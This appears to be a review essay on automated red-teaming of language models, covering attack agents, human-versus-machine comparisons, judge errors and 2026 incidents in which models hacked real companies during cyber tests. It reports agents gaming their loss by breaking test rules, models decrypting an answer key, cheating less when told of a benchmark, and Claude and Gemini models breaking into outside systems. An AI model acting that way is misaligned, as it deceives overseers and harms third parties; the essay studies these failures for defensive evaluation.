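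Together with *TASTE*, these results suggest that an agent doesn't need good judgment about ideas if testing them takes little time or compute and it has a reliable score for telling which ones don't work. Attacks on language models often meet this condition, which may be why agents have made faster progress there than in open-ended research. The condition does not hold when nobody has defined in advance what counts as a failure.

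### A written hypothesis and a tested explanation

Scientific research should also explain why something works, and a research agent's notebook can easily give the impression that it has done so. Suppose an agent hypothesizes that a target complies because the requests look like routine paperwork. It rewrites the prompts to look more official, and the success rate rises from 50% to 58%. This fits the hypothesis, but the new prompts may also be longer or more detailed, or the increase may be due to chance. To test the explanation, the agent would have to change only the official appearance, state beforehand which result would count against its hypothesis, and repeat the comparison. A good explanation should also predict when the attack will fail.

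AUTORISE requires the agent to state a hypothesis but doesn't test it. It keeps or rejects an edit based only on the score, so an edit can be kept even if the hypothesis behind it is wrong. The run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini also found only 258 successful attacks in 150 cycles, fewer than two per cycle on average, so one lucky success could often decide whether an edit was kept. *Claudini* shows convincingly that its algorithms work better, but its loop also doesn't test the agent's reasons for expecting them to.

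A mistaken explanation can also look like a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

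*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the published system that comes closest to testing its own explanations. The system looks for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before it designs an attack, it must commit to a hypothesis about why the target will fail, the condition that makes the failure possible, and the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the target accepts a claim of ownership in place of proof, which would be refuted if the target turned out to check ownership. After the attack, a separate session of the model compares the hypothesis with the record of what the target did and classifies the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

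To pass, an explanation needs at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and a reliability score of at least 0.6. The score is (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of conclusive tests. An explanation with three confirmations passes if it has one refutation (4/6, or 0.67) but fails if it has two (4/7, or 0.57). The 117 explanations that passed had 574 confirmations and 85 refutations in total.

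Mao and colleagues then used the explanations to write attacks for new cases, with one attempt at each and no further search. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival system, a version of AUTORISE, and about 37% for the attacks that came with the benchmarks. Some of the lead probably came from better models, because the new system used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as researchers, while most rivals wrote their attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. Mao and colleagues also ran their system with Qwen against one of the three target models, in a comparison that left out AUTORISE. Their system tied with the best rival on one benchmark, led by 1 point on another and led by nearly 11 on the third.

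When the system did not have to say what would refute its hypothesis, its success rate on new cases fell by an average of 13.4 points, with a drop in all six combinations of benchmark and coding agent. In one of these combinations, Mao and colleagues also removed the critic, a fresh session that reviews the explanations every ten rounds. Success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases dropped by 17.8 points. An agent can therefore seem to be learning at the same rate while its explanations become much less useful.

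An explanation can be more useful without being true, and the explanations that Kang and colleagues got from their targets had the same problem. A better test is to remove the supposed cause. Mao and colleagues sorted the explanations into families and wrote a patch to address the supposed cause in each, for example by checking authorisation before a privileged action. Together, the patches reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41.1 percentage points, to about 35%. The best general-purpose filter left the rate 14.4 points higher than the patches did.

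This is much better evidence about causes than a rising score, because the explanations correctly predicted what would reduce the failures. But a language model decided whether each test confirmed the hypothesis, and it may have been too lenient toward a hypothesis from another session of the same model. About a third of the attacks also succeeded despite the patches. Mao and colleagues tested each family's patch only on that family's own attacks, so a patch might have worked simply by making the target more cautious about everything. Testing it on the other families' attacks and on ordinary work would help show whether the explanation was correct or the patch had just made the agent stricter in general.

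## Do automated systems now find more than human testers?

Researchers have given opposite answers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that people were still the stronger attackers. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its trained attacker, had succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Automated attackers improved in between, but the two studies probably counted human success differently, and neither shows that the human and automated attacks involved equal effort.

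An older comparison shows how much the test conditions can matter. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that expert human testers got past several defences that had cut the success rate of automated attacks to almost zero on standard benchmarks. But the testers could hold a conversation with the target, as real users can, while most of the automated attacks consisted of a single message. The people may have won because they were better attackers or because they had more turns.

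### 214,271 attempts on a public platform

The security company Dreadnode runs a free website called Crucible where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the player has to make the system reveal a secret string, called a flag, which a program then checks. Players can type into a chat window or write code that sends the messages.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. It reports that automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is one user working on one challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

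| How the user worked | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |

The 69.5% figure combines the last two rows. In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user also worked by hand. Such a case counts as an automated success even if the user typed the message that succeeded.

Automation would look better than it is if people had saved it for the challenges that suited it. A rough check using the results for each challenge suggests that manual users would still have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as automated users. Without two challenges that nobody solved by hand, the success rates are about 54% for manual work and 72% for automation. The choice of challenge therefore explains at most some of the gap. Mulla and colleagues also point out that automation tends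 to be used on harder challenges, because people who can solve a challenge in a few minutes have no reason to write a program.

Persistence probably explains more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. At a success rate of 1.97% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of at least one success, and 472 would almost certainly produce one. To some extent, the study compares people who kept trying with people who gave up, because it used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated. Its first rule labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, and the number of requests was also the strongest signal in the classifier that handled less obvious cases.

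The advantage is still real, since the ability to keep trying is much of the reason to use a program. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But we can't conclude from the study that programs choose better attacks than people do. Manual solutions were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, though this too is partly because people solve the easy challenges by hand.

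### Agents working alone

People wrote and directed much of the automation on Crucible. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Crucible challenges to language models working as agents. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human player and could run its own programs. It had up to 100 steps per run and normally ten runs per challenge.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61%), and 46.9% of its runs succeeded. The leading models averaged a 49% success rate on prompt injection, but even the best of them stayed below 26% on challenges that required breaking into the surrounding software or inferring a model's training data from its outputs. These models are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do much better.

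Dawson and colleagues also found that the agents took minutes on challenges that typically took people hours or days, and were more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. The earlier Crucible study measured human times from a person's first attempt to the solution, including any nights and weekends in between. If the human times in *AIRTBench* were measured the same way, much of the 5,000-fold difference is time that people spent away from the keyboard. The difference would still matter to a developer waiting for results, but it wouldn't measure how much work the agents and people did.

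### A crowd against a single search

Nasr and colleagues' competition had over 500 participants. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with a harmful action, which the participant had to cause by prompt injection. Participants saw only a pseudonym for the model and didn't know whether a defence was in place. Whoever wrote the shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and the seven highest scorers shared another $14,600.

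Participants and the automated evolutionary search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

In the human testers' 100%, a scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, so the comparison is between hundreds of people and one run of the search. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break about 90% of them and four would break 99%. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller. But Nasr and colleagues think more runs would help the search significantly, because its results varied so much between runs.

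Comparing one person with one run is fairer. The best participant led the search by about two scenarios out of 29, and the search beat the other two people who tried them all. This supports the claim that an excellent tester was about as good as the best automated search of 2025, which is narrower than the claim the 100% figure seems to support. Even in this comparison the effort was unequal, because people spent more time on some scenarios than on others.

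The success rates per attempt show how unreliable an open competition can be as a measuring tool. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, participants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts with no defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. A filter shouldn't make a model easier to hijack, so the people who attacked the filtered version were probably more skilled or had already practised on the undefended one.

### GPT-Red and the missing details

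OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of another competition, which the security company Gray Swan first held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

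In an OpenAI test with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test as a rerun of the 2025 test.

The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the original participants together broke. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful attacks, using at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios, or about a third of the total. The real share could be much higher. Participants broke 35% of the scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest share of any model.

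In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain the figure or give the number of human testers, their attempts or their pay. It may have averaged over individual testers, recruited different people, or used a stricter definition of success. An average over individuals would be a poor measure of human ability because it would mostly describe casual participants. In the original competition, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each.

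The original participants were also at a disadvantage. They didn't know which model they were attacking, and they made fewer attempts on GPT-5.1 than on any other model because it was added only for the last wave. The prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt. GPT-Red, by contrast, benefited from a very large training run.

GPT-Red very probably beats a typical human participant at this kind of task by a wide margin. It is still unclear whether it beats the best few participants or the whole crowd combined. OpenAI could settle this by giving GPT-Red and the participants the same target, information and number of attempts, then reporting the results for the best individual and for everyone together.

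### What a success rate leaves out

Even a perfectly matched comparison would count broken scenarios rather than discoveries. In Gray Swan's competition, a group of 63 near-identical attacks, all written by one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These would count as 21 results, though a developer might need to fix only one underlying weakness. A completely new kind of attack that worked in a single scenario would add only one to the count.

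Automated systems can evidently find new kinds of attack. OpenAI issued a security update for its Atlas browser after its internal automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. An early version of GPT-Red found a class called "fake chain-of-thought", though people may have found it first. Dziemian and colleagues sorted human attempts from a competition held in late 2025 by strategy, and the most successful strategy has the same name. It appears in 13,878 attempts. OpenAI dates the precursors of GPT-Red to the first half of 2026, after the competition. The two may not be the same discovery, because OpenAI's class consists of direct injections and the competition covered indirect ones.

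A success rate also doesn't measure severity. In one of the competition's scenarios, the agent marked an important email as read, so the user would miss a deadline. In another, it put a backdoor into the user's software. Each counts as one success. The requirement to hide the attack accounts for part of the difference in severity, because a user who notices the damage can try to undo it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about half of those its reply also met the other conditions for a success. In many of the rest, the user could have spotted the attack.

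The attackers in these comparisons were also given their goals, so they didn't have to work out what could go wrong. Gray Swan's participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. When GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office, it had three set objectives, one of which was to cancel another customer's order. Choosing a goal that matters requires knowing who uses a product, what they rely on it for and which mistakes would be serious.

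Knowledge of the product also affects whether a test is realistic. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios from real transcripts of coding agents, and attacks in these scenarios succeeded 2.5% of the time. In scenarios with other tools, where a language model simulated some of the results, the rate was 4.8%. They suspect the difference in realism explains part of this gap, though the coding tasks may also have been harder to attack for other reasons.

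### Why developers still use human testers

OpenAI, which has the most impressive result for automation, says it will scale up GPT-Red alongside human and third-party red-teaming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or unfold over several messages, and that human testers will continue to cover both. The human testers of 2024 also had their advantage in long conversations.

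In an earlier article, OpenAI described people as a source of diverse problems and examples, and automation as a way to produce more of them. The company now uses GPT-Red partly this way, giving it an attack that a person devised and asking for every variation. If a variation works, both the person and the model have contributed to the finding, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit when comparing human testers with automated systems.

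Other developers are paying for human attacks too. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest that began in October 2026. That is seven and a half times the prize money in the competition that OpenAI copied. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six earlier rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, so the demand has been sustained. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted testers sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards.

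Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Regional experts could be especially useful for finding problems that a success rate misses, because an answer that is harmful in one country may look harmless to a tester or judging model that doesn't know the local context.

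This spending shows that developers expect to learn something from human testers, but not that people find more per dollar than automated systems do, and the sponsors may want the attacks mainly as training data. Human testers are also becoming harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The top performer in the company's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules.

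## How does a pipeline know that a finding is real?

Success rates for both human and automated testers depend on who or what decides whether an attack succeeded. A human tester usually reads the replies. An automated pipeline produces far too many for people to read, so it relies on a judge, usually another language model.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or mark a failure as a success (a false positive). False positives do more damage in a search than in a one-off test, because the search builds on whatever scores well. A harmless reply that the judge misclassifies gets the same score as one that gives harmful help, so if the harmless kind is easier to produce, the search will mostly collect that kind.

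Repeated attempts are enough to produce a false finding. Suppose a target never gives harmful help, but a judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as successful attacks. If the errors are independent, 100 attempts at one request will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time. An attacker that learns from the verdicts can produce one sooner, because it can repeat whatever caused the judge's errors.

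*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the replies. One method, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but it came last once each method's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of reported successes that are real. The paper also found that replies didn't consistently become more harmful as the attacks progressed.

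The paper's title refers to a test of four judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, in which the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. That figure would be misleading for judges in general, because the test used only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. Every harmless reply in it was therefore one that at least one judge had got wrong. But a search also keeps the replies that a judge has marked as harmful, so the result is a reasonable guide to how far a second judge can be trusted to check its findings.

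The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the passed replies were really harmful. It prints 78%, but its counts imply 22%. The lower figure fits better with its statement that low harm ratings were the most common. If 22% is correct, nearly four in five of the labelled "successes" were false.

Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

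### Discussing a topic and helping with it

In AUTORISE, a coding agent rewrites an attack program to raise a score based mostly on the attack success rate. Three language models from different companies decide by majority vote whether each attack succeeded. Because the score depends heavily on their verdicts, Gautam and colleagues checked this three-model judge before the main experiments.

They tested it on 1,100 pairs of prompts and replies from three public collections, which people had already labelled. At first, the three models followed a published rubric, or written scoring instructions. This rubric led them to pass many replies that discussed a forbidden topic without giving harmful help. For example, a reply that explains why phishing works and one that writes the phishing email might both pass. In the smallest collection, fewer than half of the replies the judge passed were real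 successes.

Gautam and colleagues then wrote a new rubric for judging whether the reply gives usable instructions or otherwise makes harm easier. The table shows averages over the three collections. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches.

| Rubric | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| New | 91.3% | 86.0% |

The new rubric misses slightly more real successes, but that seems better than letting the search learn to write prompts that only get the target to talk about a subject. Both tests used the same three models and the same labelled pairs, so the improvement comes from the instructions alone.

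The check can't rule out mistakes that only a search would find. The labelled replies came from existing collections, but the agent then searched for prompts that this particular judge would pass.

### How 91% precision can become 7%

Yuan and colleagues also compared their judge with human raters on 200 request-reply pairs from AgenticRed's results. The judge had labeled 151 of these as successes and 49 as failures. Five people assessed each pair. Measured against their majority verdict, the judge had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.91. Its specificity, the share of real failures that it rejects, was only 0.75.

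These figures imply that the people counted 148 real successes and 52 real failures. The judge passed 138 of the successes and 13 of the failures, so its precision was 138/151, or 0.91. That precision is high partly because about three-quarters of the attacks in the sample had really succeeded, which left few failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

If a is the true success rate, the precision is

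recall × a / (recall × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a)).

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts, assuming that the judge's recall and specificity stay the same.

| True success rate | Real successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 690 | 65 | 91% |
| 20% | 186 | 200 | 48% |
| 2% | 19 | 245 | 7% |

In the last row, only 20 attempts succeed. The judge identifies about 19 of them, but it also counts a quarter of the 980 failures as successes. The pipeline therefore reports 264 successes, and about 13 out of 14 of them are false.

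A better judge has the same problem in a milder form. The published results for AUTORISE's judge imply that, in the two larger collections, about half the replies were real successes and the judge passed about 4% of the failures. Its precision, the share of passed replies that were real successes, was about 96% there. If only 2% of the replies had been real successes, its precision would have been about 31%.

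The 7% is a warning rather than an estimate of AgenticRed's precision, because the sample contained only 52 real failures and the judge's specificity could easily lie anywhere between about 62% and 85%. Specificity also depends on what the failures look like. In an early trial, before AgenticRed's systems could query the target, the reported success rates were between 0% and 2%. A judge that passed a quarter of all failures would have reported about 25%. If the judge was the same, it must reject plain refusals reliably and make most of its mistakes on replies that engage with the request. An effective search produces more and more of these replies, so the judge may become less reliable as the search goes on.

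Yuan and colleagues conclude from the human study that their attacks are real and not a result of reward hacking. This conclusion is well supported for the finished systems, which succeed on most requests. They also scored the attacks with a second judge that was not used in the search. On the small Llama 2 model, AgenticRed's average score was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Fitting to the first judge could explain that lead only if the two judges share the same weaknesses.

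### Claudini's shortcuts

An exact score doesn't prevent reward hacking. In *Claudini*, agents wrote algorithms that search for strings of tokens, and a program calculated the loss, so no judge could misread a reply. The agents still found ways to lower the loss without writing a better algorithm.

In one run against OpenAI's safety filter, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped finding legitimate improvements after about 95 versions and began changing the test conditions. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, and it started each search from the best string of the previous one instead of from scratch. It also tried many random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and kept the luckiest. The loss on the request used for development fell sharply, but a test on held-out requests showed that these versions did no good there.

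GPT-5.5 used a different kind of shortcut. Its task was to find a 15-token input that would make a model produce 10 particular random tokens. It found that the 10 tokens would fit inside the input, so it could start the search with them already there. The rules allowed this, but it was not an improvement in the search method.

The held-out test did not expose this shortcut. The shortcut's loss was 0.09 on the development cases and 0.04 on the held-out ones, lower on both than the best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6. The held-out cases used new tokens, but the input was still longer than the output, so the shortcut also worked on them. A person had to recognise that the result was not what the researchers wanted, exclude it and tell the agent to stop.

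The researchers later tried the same version on a different task, prompt injection against MetaSecAlign, where it did worse than the best human-written algorithm they had tuned. This poor result would have been a warning even if nobody had read the code. But a pipeline can run such a test only if someone has chosen a second task that lacks the first one's loophole.

### Lucky scores and attacks that don't repeat

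Claude exploited luck deliberately by searching over random seeds, but most searches tend to favour candidates with lucky scores by accident. In AUTORISE, even an edit that has no effect will beat the previous score about half the time. The agent then keeps the edit, and its notes contain a hypothesis that appears to have worked.

More testing reduces the problem but can be expensive. In their experiment on competition mathematics, Gideoni and colleagues would have had to repeat each question more than 60 times, at over 20 times the usual cost, to reduce the standard deviation of a program's measured accuracy to half a percentage point. They estimate that a search that retests only the most promising fifth of its candidates costs half as much as one that tests every candidate thoroughly.

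Individual attacks need retesting too, because the target's replies vary. When Gautam and colleagues sent AUTORISE's prompts again, about 29% of the successful attacks worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates were stable. An attack that works 29% of the time still exposes a serious weakness, since an attacker can send it repeatedly. If every prompt had that same 29% chance, a pipeline that replayed each finding once would discard 71% of them. If it replayed each finding five times and kept those that worked at least once, it would discard about 18% (0.71^5).

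Replaying an attack checks whether the target's reply was a fluke. It does little to catch a judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of reply, because the judge will probably misclassify it again.

### Distant prompts and distinct failures

A pipeline also has to decide whether two successful attacks are two findings or one. Most systems compare the prompts' embeddings. AgenticRed's variety-seeking version scores a successful prompt by its average distance from the most similar earlier successes. AUTORISE counts a prompt as novel if its similarity to every prompt from the last three cycles is below 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the most similar.

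Both measures describe the text of the attack, but the developer needs to know about the weakness in the target. Like predefined grids, they can therefore make one trick applied to two subjects look like two findings, or make two weaknesses look like one. AUTORISE's measure also covers only the previous three cycles, so a trick can count as novel if the agent drops it for a while and then uses it again.

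A more useful test is whether a single repair stops both attacks. Mao and colleagues came close to this when they wrote patches for their families of attacks, but they tried each patch only on its own family, so several families could still share one cause. The test also requires changing the target, which an outside tester usually can't do.

### Comparing success rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing attackers that had very different numbers of tries. Second, the measurements must be valid, and using the same judge for both rates doesn't guarantee this.

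The paper shows why with two imaginary systems that attackers break exactly half the time. The judge correctly judges 80% of each system's replies, but its mistakes differ between the two.

| | Real successes passed | Failures passed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The reported rate is the average of the first two columns, because successes and failures are equally common. System B looks much less safe, although the only difference is how the judge reads its replies.

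Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The attack method can also affect a judge's accuracy. Strings of nonsense tokens sometimes make a target produce rambling text that a judge misclassifies as compliance, so the measured success rates of methods that use them may be too high. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method, which few do.

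Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The original study gave each method about 50 tries per request but the unaltered requests only one. When they sent the unaltered requests 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model, with its randomness turned up, 83% succeeded. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures don't establish which approach is better.

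AgenticRed's results on commercial models need the same caution, because Yuan and colleagues copied the figures for rival methods from another team's paper. AgenticRed succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, compared with 95.5% for the strongest rival. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, it succeeded on 60%, compared with 67.9% for the same rival. Gaps of this size could easily come from a different number of tries or a different judge.

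Studies can also define success differently. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Under AUTORISE's new rubric, the judge assesses whether the reply would make harm easier. A confident but useless set of instructions could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, without either judge making a mistake.

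### What a program can check

Checking for success with a program can avoid many of these problems when success is a definite event, such as an injected instruction making an agent send a file to a stranger. The program only has to look for the file and the stranger's address in the record of the agent's actions. If such a check never produces a false positive, its precision is 100% however rare real successes are. This is a good reason to trust findings about prompt injection more than findings about jailbreaks.

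But a program can confirm only what its author thought to define. It may detect that a file left the system, but not whether the file was confidential or the user had asked for it to be sent. It may also miss how a result was produced. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answer key. A program that only compared the model's answers with the correct ones would have scored these cases as successful searches.

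Other harms depend on context that no log contains. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, explain how Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, assesses whether a model's output helps with cyberattacks. They point out that working ransomware can lock a hospital's files, while an explanation of ransomware can't, even though both are on the same topic. Attackers and defenders also need many of the same tools.

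Their graders therefore give two scores. The first describes what the user asked for. Graders assign it before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious. The second describes how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium-priority finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The graders score whole conversations, since an attacker can split a job into parts that each look harmless. When the AI being tested is an agent that has built something, Oathout and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity experts decide whether what it built is dangerous.

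Judging the request and the reply separately takes more work than asking a language model for a yes or no, but it makes disagreements easier to settle, because two graders can see whether they differ about the request or the reply.

### When the target recognises the test

A developer may learn little about real use from even a correct verdict if the target behaved as it did because it suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident during UK government testing in July, separates two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if the consequences were real, so the test can overstate the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave unusually well when it thinks someone is testing its conduct. The study ran simulated scenarios in Petri, and most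 of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated in more than half of their runs.

Some test recognition may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model given such work has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the simulation. For more ordinary work, better simulations help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares handwritten tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of its normal use. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in the handwritten tests were generally much further off.

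It is harder to establish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots during hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. But the tasks that made it suspect a test may have been ones it would have handled more safely anyway. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

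*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Also telling them what the test was measuring improved their performance substantially if the description was correct and worsened it substantially if the description was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore fail it and still behave well in practice.

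*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment on a newer model that fits this pattern. In one programming task with an obvious way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The sentence told the model both that it was being tested and roughly what the test was measuring. The experiment covered a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

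Anthropic's figures suggest that models are recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, so readers can't correct for it.

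Unrealistic scenarios can mislead an automated search much as a judge's mistakes can, and the success rate won't reveal the problem. If a target misbehaves more when a scenario looks fake, a search that keeps the scenarios with the most misbehaviour will drift towards the least convincing ones. If the target behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, the search may miss a real weakness.

Reading the transcripts helps, but people make mistakes too. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from those in its solutions, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

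## What does a pipeline need before it can run unattended?

A pipeline that scores its findings correctly can still do harm while it looks for them. The attacker is often a model that won't refuse to attack. It may have tools, and nobody watches each step. In 2026, several developers saw the limits around such a model fail.

### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew about it. To measure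 what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 past runs. The search missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It realised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside computers installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

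Irregular was also testing models for other developers. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular calls a Meta model's break-in the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's tests. Google learned of this in late July and decided it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google's stated reasons, which *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal, were that Gemini had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real.

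These cases are less independent than they look, because the same firm ran the tests. But that also shows how one unchecked belief about a network connection can affect several cases.

### Limits outside the agent

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told there was no internet, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as simulated. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and regrets having relied so heavily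 on what the model said it believed.

Whichever account is right, Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the network had been closed. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents for clients, argues more generally in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that a safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can read, reinterpret or change it.

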